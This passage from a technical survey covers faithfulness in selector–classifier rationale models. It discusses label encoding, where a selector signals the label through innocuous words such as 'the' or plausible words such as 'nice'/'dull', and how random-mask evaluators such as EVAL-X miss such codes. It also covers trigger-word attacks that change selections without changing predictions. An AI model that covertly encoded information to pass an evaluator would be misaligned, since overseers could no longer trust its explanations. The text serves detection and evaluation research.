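The methods above let the classifier learn from the selector's choices, then try to limit how much those choices give away the label. REAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, instead trains the classifier on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, whatever the input. The selector learns from this classifier's loss, but the classifier never trains on the selector's masks.

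A random mask keeps "the" as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the classifier gives each label a probability of one half when it receives only "the". The code then has a cross-entropy of 0.69, clearly worse than the 0.33 for a colour phrase. The branching feature also becomes worth selecting, because the classifier can no longer infer it from the rest of the selection. REAL-X selected this feature in every example of the artificial datasets. It also selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

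On the digits, REAL-X's own classifier was right 93.8% of the time, but an independent classifier also trained on random masks was right 86.7% of the time on the same selections. The selector had probably learned to exploit peculiarities of its own classifier, which training on random masks doesn't prevent.

Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three had average ranks from 2.29 to 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible.

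Keeping each word with probability 0.5 is a poor choice for text. A random mask then keeps about 72 words of a 145-word review and almost never as few as 14, so the classifier isn't trained on selections as short as a rationale. A builder could instead draw a different selection rate for each training text, including low rates, or keep random phrases. Any rule works as long as it doesn't depend on the text's content.

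### EVAL-X and its blind spot

A classifier trained on random masks can also test an already trained selector. Jethani and colleagues call this evaluator EVAL-X, and it produced the last column of the digit table. A new classifier trained on the selector's choices would not work, because it would learn the code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to evaluation by retraining. The retraining test suggested earlier for interlocking therefore can't rule out encoding.

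A single evaluator must handle every possible mask. On the artificial datasets, which have 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could compare it with 2,048 separate models, one for each mask. The evaluator scored at most 0.027 lower than the separate models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same check isn't feasible for text because even one text has far too many possible masks.

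EVAL-X also fails to detect codes made of plausible words. In the example with "nice" and "dull", the selector keeps "nice" from positive reviews and "dull" from negative ones. The evaluator correctly treats "nice" as weak evidence for "positive" and "dull" as weak evidence for "negative", so its accuracy is 100% and doesn't reveal the code.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that this works on real film reviews. One of its two encoding methods uses nothing from the model except its predicted label, and picks words much more common under that label. The paper counts a method as detected if its score drops by more than 10% under EVAL-X. This method was never detected with selections of 10 to 100 tokens.

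Comparing probabilities reveals more than comparing accuracy. In the "nice" and "dull" example, the model's own classifier gives the right label a probability of 1 (cross-entropy 0), while the evaluator gives it only 0.625 (cross-entropy 0.47). If both classifiers are well trained, the average difference between their losses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides of Puli and colleagues' definition, so it measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves do. A badly trained evaluator would also produce a difference, so it is worth running the same comparison on random selections of the same length, which can't encode anything, to check that the difference is close to zero.

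## When the selection follows a spurious correlation

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a beer review whose writer, sitting in a smoky bar, could smell only "a malty cherry whiff" but still rated the smell positively. A standard selector–classifier model predicted this rating correctly, but every word it selected described how the beer felt in the mouth.

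Here the link between words and label is already in the data, because people who like how a beer feels usually like its smell too. In label encoding, the selector itself creates the link. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* stresses that this can happen even on clean data. EVAL-X would not detect the spurious correlation, because a classifier trained on random masks also learns that "felt very smooth" predicts a good smell rating.

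Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Invariant Rationalization* that a rationale based on a spurious correlation can still faithfully describe the model's behaviour. If the classifier predicts smell from mouthfeel, the user should see the mouthfeel words, because they reveal that the model will fail on a smooth beer with a bad smell. Highlighting the smell words instead is an improvement only if the classifier then uses them.

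### What the filtered beer reviews hide

Because the ratings of different aspects are correlated, Lei and colleagues trained on the filtered subsets of beer reviews described earlier. They stopped adding reviews to a subset when the correlation between its aspect ratings began to rise sharply, so each aspect's subset contained 5 or 6% of the corpus.

Their precision of 80 to 96% therefore comes from selectors trained on reviews with most of the misleading correlation removed. Later papers report results for the standard model trained on correlated reviews. Liu, Deng and colleagues ran the model themselves for *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), while the 2023 paper took its figures from another group. The table gives the percentage of selected words that match the human annotations for the right aspect.

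| Training reviews | Amount selected | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, Lei and colleagues | 7–14% | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Unfiltered, run in 2024 | 9–11% | 79.2 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Unfiltered, figures reused in 2023 | 10% | 32.4 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| Most correlated half, Chang and colleagues | 10 words | 13.5 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

Correlation can't explain the whole drop, because the models also differ in their gradient methods and in whether they predict a rating or one of two classes. The two middle rows use the same corpus and nominally the same model, yet their results for look differ by 47 points. Tuning evidently matters a great deal, so beating only the reused figures is weak evidence for a new method.

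The filter also needs ratings for the other aspects. Most datasets have only one label per text, so a builder usually can't remove the correlated examples this way. The results on unfiltered reviews are therefore probably the better guide to what to expect.

### Why mutual information can favour the wrong phrase

As noted earlier, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the mutual information between the selection $Z$ and the label $Y$:

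$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before reading any text, and it is fixed. $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the selection, and it equals the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach from that selection. The papers call maximizing $H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$ the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. It measures how well the selected words predict the label, regardless of why they predict it.

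The following probabilities adapt an example by Chang and colleagues. Half of all beers have a high smell rating. Reviewers often describe smells in neutral terms, so the remark about smell points to the right rating in only 90% of reviews. Their closing verdict on the beer is blunter and points to the right smell rating in 92%.

| | High smell rating | Low smell rating |
|---|---|---|
| Smell remark favourable | 0.45 | 0.05 |
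| Smell remark unfavourable | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Verdict favourable | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Verdict unfavourable | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The cross-entropy is 0.33 with the smell remark and 0.28 with the verdict, so the mutual information is 0.37 and 0.41, respectively. A selector that can keep only one of them should keep the verdict, and a better gradient estimator would only make that choice more likely.

In the original example, the smell remark, the verdict and a remark about the palate each match the rating 90% of the time. All three then score equally under MMI, and the length penalty favours the shortest. Even when the smell remark predicts the rating best, interlocking can cause the two networks to converge on another phrase.

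### Invariance across environments

Chang and colleagues propose splitting the training data into groups, called environments, in which the aspects relate to each other differently. The environments could be brands of beer, because some brands look better than they taste. The words that determine the rating should relate to it in the same way in every environment, unlike words that merely accompany it.

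Suppose that in a second environment 60% of smell remarks are favourable instead of 50%, and that nothing else about how the reviews arise changes. The probabilities of a correct prediction become:

| Phrase | Favourable phrase: first / second environment | Unfavourable phrase: first / second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Verdict | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
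| Palate | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.88 |

Only the remark about smell means the same as before. High ratings are now more common, so a favourable verdict is right more often and an unfavourable one less often.

Their method, INVRAT, turns this into a training objective with three networks:

1. The selector picks words.
2. One classifier predicts the label from these words, with loss $L$. A second classifier also receives the environment, with loss $L_{\text{env}}$.
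3. The selector minimises $L+\lambda\max(0,\,L-L_{\text{env}})$, along with the usual penalties on the mask.

If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the selected words must relate to the label differently in different environments, and the selector is penalized. In the example, the difference between the two losses is zero for the smell remark and about 0.001 for the verdict, which is small compared with a loss of 0.32. Such a weak signal would easily get lost, so the environments have to differ more than they do in the example, or $\lambda$ has to be large.

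Chang and colleagues first tested INVRAT on film reviews to which they had added punctuation. In one training environment, 90% of sentences in positive reviews began with a comma and 90% of those in negative reviews began with a full stop. In the other, both figures were 70%. They reversed the pattern in the test data. The standard model selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and predicted 72.3% of labels correctly. INVRAT never selected it and predicted 87.1% correctly. The complement classifier, one of the remedies for label encoding, would do harm here because it penalises a selector for leaving out predictive tokens and would therefore force the punctuation into the rationale.

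They ranked the beer reviews by how well the other aspects predicted the target rating. They used the most predictable quarter as one environment and the next quarter as the other. The table gives the overlap with human markings for selections of 20 words.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With complement classifier | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
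| INVRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

With selections of 10 words, the advantage remained large only for look. For smell, INVRAT was level with the complement classifier.

Chang and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on the less correlated half of the reviews. This helped all three methods, because a model that predicts smell from palate does badly on those reviews, so the choice already favours better selections. If a builder has filtered data, a good way to use it is to train on ordinary reviews and validate on the filtered ones.

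The method depends on finding environments in which the misleading correlations change and the true relation does not. Liu and colleagues object that this requires prior knowledge of what is misleading, and that the method will miss unknown correlations. The classifier still receives only the selected words, so the faithfulness guarantee is the same as before, but the selections agree better with people's. In the punctuation test, the higher accuracy on reversed data shows that the classifier had learned from better evidence, which overlap scores can't show.

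### Conditional independence

Other approaches need no environments. Antognini and Faltings select text for several concepts at once, for example. Liu and colleagues start from the idea that, once the remark about smell is known, the rest of the review should say nothing more about the smell rating. They call their criterion minimum conditional dependence, or MCD. The selection should make the label independent of the unselected words, which means that the label has the same probabilities given the selection as given the whole text $X$:

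$$P(Y\mid Z)=P(Y\mid X).$$

They prove that this holds exactly when the selection contains every direct cause of the label, provided that the label does not causally affect the text.

The classifier learns to predict the true labels from both the full text and the selected words. The selector minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions from the full text and from the selection, plus the length and switch penalties, so it doesn't learn from the true labels directly.

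The new criterion is closer to the old one than the paper suggests. Averaged over all texts, the divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid Z)\big)\big]=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the selection, so with exact probabilities MCD ranks selections in the same order as mutual information. It would therefore still choose the verdict over the smell remark in the example with a 92% verdict.

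Any gains presumably come from how the networks are trained. The selector is trained to match a full-text prediction, which is less noisy than a single label. The classifier also trains on complete texts, so it learns from words that the selector has not yet passed on. Results fit this explanation in the earlier test where the selector is deliberately made to start by signalling the label through the first word. MCD ended with an overlap of 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR.

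The causal assumption is also doubtful for beer reviews. The reviewers wrote the text and gave the ratings themselves, whereas Liu and colleagues suppose that annotators read the comments and then assign the rating. A closing verdict may well reflect a rating the reviewer already had in mind, and Chang and colleagues model the relation this way. In their example, a favourable smell remark makes a high rating 90% likely. Adding a favourable verdict raises this to 99%, while adding an unfavourable one lowers it to 50%. The verdict is still informative once the smell remark is known, so a selection that satisfies the criterion must include both.

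Liu and colleagues treat faithfulness as guaranteed by the design, because the unselected words can't contribute to the prediction. They measure only accuracy and overlap with human markings.

### Scoring what remains after removal

The 2024 paper asks what happens to the prediction when the selected words are gone. Its criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), rewards the selector for a large divergence between the prediction from the full text and the prediction from the rest:

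$$\max_{Z}\;\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{-Z})\big),$$

where $X_{-Z}$ is the text without the selection. This is close to comprehensiveness, used here as a training objective instead of a test.

An example from the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues helps to compare this with mutual information. A beer's brand is either good or bad. The remarks about smell and taste each match the quality of the brand 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell remark 90% of the time. The taste remark then matches the smell rating in 75.6% of reviews, although it plays no part in determining it. From these numbers one can work out how the two criteria score each selection:

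| Selected remark | Cross-entropy from the selection (lower is better) | Divergence after removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.69 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.56 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Under mutual information, a selector that starts with irrelevant words can improve its score by moving to the taste remark, where it may get stuck. Under MRD, the taste remark scores no better than irrelevant words, because removing it changes nothing while the smell remark remains. Only selecting the smell remark improves the score.

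This works less well when a review contains the same evidence twice. If the reviewer praises the smell in two sentences, removing one leaves the other, so the selector gets little reward until it removes both. The criterion also depends on the same causal assumption as MCD. In Chang and colleagues' example, where the verdict reflects the rating, removing the verdict does exactly as much damage as removing the smell remark, so MRD can't distinguish them.

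The larger problem is faithfulness. The classifier trains on the full text and on the text without the selection, but never on the selection itself. This removes the design's main guarantee, that the prediction rests on the selected words alone, unless the builder trains a new classifier on the selections, as FRESH does. Liu and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that they want to explain the connection between texts and labels, not the output of a particular model. That aim is legitimate, but a classifier that reads the full review may still use the taste remark, and the rationale would then leave out a word that affected the prediction.

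### Results on the unfiltered reviews

The table gives the overlap with human markings when each method selects about 10% of the words. All the models use small recurrent networks. The INVRAT figures and the reused figures for the standard model come from the same outside paper.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, reused figures | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Standard model, run in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
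| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

MCD gains 40 points for look over the reused figures, but 3.9 points over the standard model that Liu and colleagues ran themselves. Its gain over that model for palate is only 0.7 points. The standard model also beats INVRAT on all three aspects, which reflects the reused figures more than the merits of invariance. The large gains for smell are partly due to an unstable baseline, whose overlap had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across five seeds.

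The comparison is steadier when about 20% of the words are selected. MCD beats the 2024 run of the standard model by 3.5 to 8.8 points, and MRD beats it by 5.9 to 10.6. On hotel reviews, where the ratings are less correlated, MRD gains only 1.0 to 3.2 points at a selection rate of 10%. The smaller gain is consistent with MRD helping mainly when aspects are correlated.

The human-marked test reviews are also mostly positive. By the 2023 paper's count, the look aspect has 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones, and the other two aspects are nearly as unbalanced. The overlap scores therefore provide almost no evidence about how these models explain negative predictions.

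### Input utilisation

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu et al., 2025) also replaces mutual information, but for a different reason. Its selector maximises the length of the classifier's vector for the selected words, on the assumption that a network responds strongly only to features it has learned.

That assumption doesn't separate true evidence from misleading evidence. A classifier that has learned to predict smell from the verdict will respond strongly to the verdict, and the selector will keep choosing it. The method is meant for incomplete selections. To show that problem, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the words in human-marked rationales with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place, adding the rest hardly lowered the classifier's loss, but the vector kept getting longer.

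The paper apparently has no results on correlated beer reviews. Its training set for look contains 16,891 positive and 16,891 negative reviews, the same numbers that the 2023 paper lists for the filtered data. On these reviews, with about 15% of the words selected, the overlap rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for look and from 65.8 to 68.7 for smell. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points for look and 5.2 for smell. The classifier still receives only the selected words, so the guarantee holds. The experiments again measure agreement with people and do not test faithfulness.

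## Testing whether the selected text is faithful

Developers can test whether a rationale is faithful in four steps. They first check what the classifier receives, then score the selection by removing words, then edit the text to see how the selector's choices change, and finally compare the selection with words that people marked. The order matters because a failure in an early step undermines the later results. For example, if unselected words leak into the classifier, the later scores don't measure the effect of the selected words alone.

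### Checking what the classifier receives

The replacement test described earlier keeps the mask fixed, changes one unselected word and checks that the prediction stays the same. A stricter version replaces all the unselected words at once. In the beer example, the six words about the colour stay in place, and words from a review of a different beer replace the other fifty-odd. The predicted rating should not change by more than rounding error. The new words must take up as many tokens as the old ones, because moving the selected words may affect the prediction. The test needs only two classifier runs per text, so a builder can apply it to the whole test set.

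A model that passes has no leak through the content of the unselected words, at least on the texts tested. The test can't detect information in the positions of the selected words or in the selector's choice of them, because it holds both fixed.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues compute both scores by subtraction. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $j$ on the full text $x$, where $j$ is the class it predicts for that text. With $r$ as the rationale and $x\setminus r$ as the text without it,

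$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j,\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j.$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a high rating for look a probability of 0.92 given the full review, 0.88 given only the colour phrase and 0.35 given the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the probability falls less when only the rationale remains. A negative score means the probability is higher with the rationale alone than with the full review.

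Methods that rank words instead of selecting them have no fixed rationale, so the benchmark averages each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. DeYoung and colleagues also report the scores for randomly ranked words. The table gives sufficiency, then comprehensiveness, for three of their datasets. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of a text.

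| Ranking | Movies | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 / 0.058 | 0.122 / 0.034 | 0.487 / 0.081 |
| Attention | 0.097 / 0.129 | 0.122 / 0.037 | 0.583 / 0.105 |
| LIME | 0.093 / 0.187 | 0.014 / 0.212 | 0.389 / 0.437 |

A sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER is no better than that of random words. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention are less sufficient than random ones. A selector's scores therefore need to be compared with those of random selections of the same length, preferably random phrases if the selector picks phrases.

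### Choosing a classifier to do the scoring

It isn't obvious how to compute these scores for a selector–classifier model, because its normal output for a review already comes from the rationale alone. Comparing that output with the classifier's probability on the rationale gives a sufficiency of exactly 0 for every text, even if the selector picks words at random. Getting a figure like the 0.92 above requires bypassing the selector and giving the classifier the whole review, though it may never have been trained on whole reviews.

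The model's own classifier is even less reliable for this test when the selector encodes the label. In the earlier example, where the code is "the" or a full stop, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1 from "the" alone, so a sufficiency score computed with it can't reveal the problem. An evaluator trained on random masks might give that label a probability of 0.92 on the full review, 0.50 on "the" alone, and 0.92 on the review without "the". Sufficiency is then 0.42 and comprehensiveness is 0, so both scores show that the selection contains no evidence.

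Jethani and colleagues found the same contrast in models trained on chest X-rays, about half of which show the disease. Using L2X's selections, its own classifier was right 75.0% of the time, but the evaluator only 54.0%. As explained earlier, an evaluator can still miss a code made of plausible words unless one also compares probabilities.

### The out-of-distribution objection

An ordinary classifier trained on full reviews is no better for this test because, as noted earlier for blanked-out words, its confidence may drop only because the input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of this objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing the words certainly caused the drop.

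Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the prediction also depends on the random starting parameters and other chance factors in training. Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the model couldn't have learned from the data what to predict for it. Every importance score for this model still depends on that prediction.

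Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words affects a model's accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random. The models usually kept the most accuracy when mask tokens replaced the missing words or when the network blocked attention to them. With BERT on film-review sentences, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same data, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Two papers that remove words differently can therefore report different scores for the same rationales.

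Their remedy is to also train the classifier on shortened texts. Each training batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, both with the original label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished.

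The explanation scores often got worse, which suggests that some of the earlier good scores were artefacts. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. On SNLI, these sets had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points with ordinary models, slightly better than the full text. After the new training, the average rose to 15.4 points, which is worse. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Odd fragments push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1 more easily than they do a newly trained model's. A search can exploit this, and a selector trained against a fixed full-text classifier could too.

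In a selector–classifier model, the mismatch is reversed. The classifier is trained on short selections, not on full reviews or reviews with the selection removed, so comprehensiveness is the less reliable score. Training it on full texts and random selections would cover all three kinds of input, but this has to replace training on the selector's own choices. A classifier trained on both could still learn the code, because random masks hardly ever keep only "the".

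Hase and colleagues object to separate evaluators because the scores may not describe the model that made the prediction. This is true, but a separate evaluator estimates how much evidence the selected words contain, while the model's own classifier shows how that model uses them. It makes sense to publish both scores.

### Editing the text and running the selector again

If the mask is fixed, changing an unselected word cannot affect the prediction. If the selector runs again on the edited text, the change can affect the prediction, but only through the selector's choice of words. This gives a fairly direct test for a dominant selector. In the beer review, for example, we can replace "delicious" with "dull" and run the whole model again. If the predicted look rating falls, a word outside the rationale influenced it. A single case could be an accident, so the test should cover many reviews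 and include edits to neutral words. If changing unselected opinion words affects the predictions much more often than changing unselected neutral words, the rationales leave out part of what determines the predictions.

Zheng and colleagues tested gentler edits, which should not change the selection. They trained a HardKuma model and a policy-gradient model on the five-class film-review sentences of SST, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. For example, they changed "piece" to "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". They used BERT to generate 30 words that fit the sentence, and made the edit only if one of them was also a synonym in the WordNet dictionary. Five graduate students checked 100 edits and judged that 91 kept the sentiment, and that the original rationale still supported the prediction in all 91.

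The table covers only edits that left the model's predicted label unchanged.

| | HardKuma | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Edits that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Selection changes at the edited word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The policy-gradient selector mostly responded to an edit by adding or dropping the edited word. The HardKuma selector changed its selection more often, and about 70% of its changes involved other words, often five or more words from the edit. The instability was spread across many sentences, so a builder couldn't simply flag a few difficult texts.

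This is weak evidence that one training method gives steadier selections than the other. Zheng and colleagues trained only one HardKuma model, and from seven policy-gradient models they picked the one with the closest selection rate. They also counted every non-zero HardKuma value as selected, so a word that moved from 0 to a small fraction counted as a full change.

An unstable rationale can still show exactly what the classifier received. But it can mislead a user who compares two nearly identical reviews, finds different highlights, and concludes that the model treated the reviews differently for a reason. Because Zheng and colleagues excluded edits that changed the label, their figures also can't be used to estimate how often unselected words decide the prediction.

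### Adding a misleading sentence

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* tests whether selectors can ignore text that is irrelevant to the label. At test time, it adds one sentence to each text without changing the correct answer. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 or 2%. Sentences designed to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review, lowered them far more.

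The paper compares a full-text BERT model with two other BERT-based models, SPECTRA and the information-bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues. The table gives each model's score before and after adding the misleading sentence. The second score is an average of the results with the sentence at the start and at the end. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. SQuAD is a set of questions whose answers appear in a passage.

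| Dataset | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, look | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On beer reviews, selection clearly protects the classifier from the attack. The full-text model falls below the 68.9% it would get by always choosing the more common label, while both selector models lose less than 6 points. The selector models also lose less than the full-text model on FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, but partly because they start lower. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scores highest after the attack.

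The hotel result is the opposite, and the selections help explain it. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the information-bottleneck selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", it picked it 50% of the time. The selector trained on beer reviews picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel selector had apparently learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

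This failure barely changed the overlap with human markings. On the hotel data, overlap fell from 23.5 to 22.6, while accuracy fell by almost 35 points. The share of the inserted sentence that the selector picks is a more useful measure, and it requires no human markings.

The position of the misleading sentence also matters a great deal. On SQuAD, the information-bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. A stress test that always adds text at the end would have missed most of this drop.

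Training the selector on human markings did not help against the attack. On MultiRC it raised the overlap with those markings from 15.8 to 36.1, but the selector picked the misleading sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. On FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, the attack lowered the scores of all the models trained this way more than those of models trained on labels alone. Inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them was simpler and worked better. For the information-bottleneck model on FEVER, this raised the score under attack from 82.6 to 87.0.

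These tests measure how well the selector resists distraction, which isn't the same as faithfulness. If the hotel model predicts "dirty" because of the car and highlights the sentence about the car, the user can find the mistake. A selection that changes while the prediction stays the same is more worrying, because measuring accuracy won't reveal the change. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) searches for trigger words that, when inserted into the text, change the selection but not the prediction. It reports that existing models are highly vulnerable, that those with BERT are generally more vulnerable, and that human-marked rationales don't prevent the changes. Adversarial training makes predictions more robust but did not significantly stabilize the selections.

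### Treating human agreement as plausibility

Overlap with human markings comes last because high overlap can't make up for failing the earlier tests. The *ERASER* benchmark measures it in two ways. Token F1 combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. The other measure compares a selected phrase with a marked one. It divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the ratio exceeds 0.5. If the model selects six words, people marked eight, and five are the same, the ratio is 5/9, or 0.56, so the phrase counts as a match. With four words in common, the ratio is 4/10, and the phrase counts as a miss.

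Annotators also disagree with one another, which limits how much a high score can mean. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average token F1 was 0.87 on FEVER but 0.62 on BoolQ. On some datasets, annotators marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so a model can lose points for choosing an equally good sentence that nobody marked.

The benchmark's results show that accuracy depends little on overlap with human markings. On MultiRC, a policy-gradient model trained with human markings had a label F1 of 0.655 and a token F1 of 0.456. The same design trained on labels alone had a label F1 of 0.648 and a token F1 of zero.

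*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measured the sufficiency of human-marked words on six datasets, using four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. The same words scored quite differently depending on the model, so a good score does not prove that they contain what a model needs. Across the datasets, BERT tended to lose confidence when it received only the marked words, whereas ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, tended to gain confidence.

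The paper then describes training models to use the markings. One method, attention regularisation, adds a loss that pushes the attention weights in the last layer towards the marked words. Averaged over three seeds, it improved performance on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. The clearest gain was for BERT on recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. A second method trained a model to predict which words people had marked.

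Sufficiency predicted neither outcome well. Better sufficiency was most strongly associated with larger gains for BERT (correlation −0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For individual texts the pattern tended to reverse, and except with ModernBERT, the model was more often correct on texts with the worst sufficiency scores. Because the score depends so much on the remaining words, the paper proposes calling it "contextual impact".

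Part of this reversal probably comes from how the paper's score is calculated. The score starts from the probability of the true label on the full text, which is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. When the model is wrong, that probability can't fall much further, so the score can rarely be very high. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat a low sufficiency score as proof that the selected words are faithful. The study used human markings and ordinary classifiers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to trained selectors.

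### What to publish

Researchers should report the selection rate with every score, because most scores improve when the selector keeps more text. On MultiRC, people marked about 18% of each passage, so a selector that kept everything would have a token F1 of roughly 0.31. Researchers should measure the rate on the masks used at test time and report its spread across texts. If they trim the selections afterwards, as Jain and colleagues did to compare methods at equal length, they should also report the rate before trimming, because it shows whether a selector kept everything or nothing.

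A single summary figure can hide a failed run. If five seeds give accuracies of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.49, the failure can't be seen from either the best run (0.84) or the median (0.82). The mean is 0.76, which is lower than the four successful runs and far higher than the failed one. Listing all five accuracies takes one line and shows the failure. Summary figures for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and overlap can hide failed runs too, and these scores can also be listed by seed.

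The results should include failed runs, and the builder should define failure in advance, for example as an empty selection on more than half the texts. In one table, DeYoung and colleagues mark two policy-gradient results with a dagger because training had degenerated. Five other rows also show an overlap of zero but have no dagger, so a reader can't tell whether training degenerated there too.

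It also helps if builders state how many models they trained and how they chose among them. Zheng and colleagues do this in an appendix, which shows that their comparison used one model of each kind. Builders should also disclose any use of human markings in choosing settings or the final model.

To interpret the removal tests, a reader needs to know which classifier scored the texts, what data it was trained on, how the words were removed and how random selections of the same length scored. Releasing the selected words for every test text, including those selected in failed runs, lets others repeat the evaluator test without retraining the selector.
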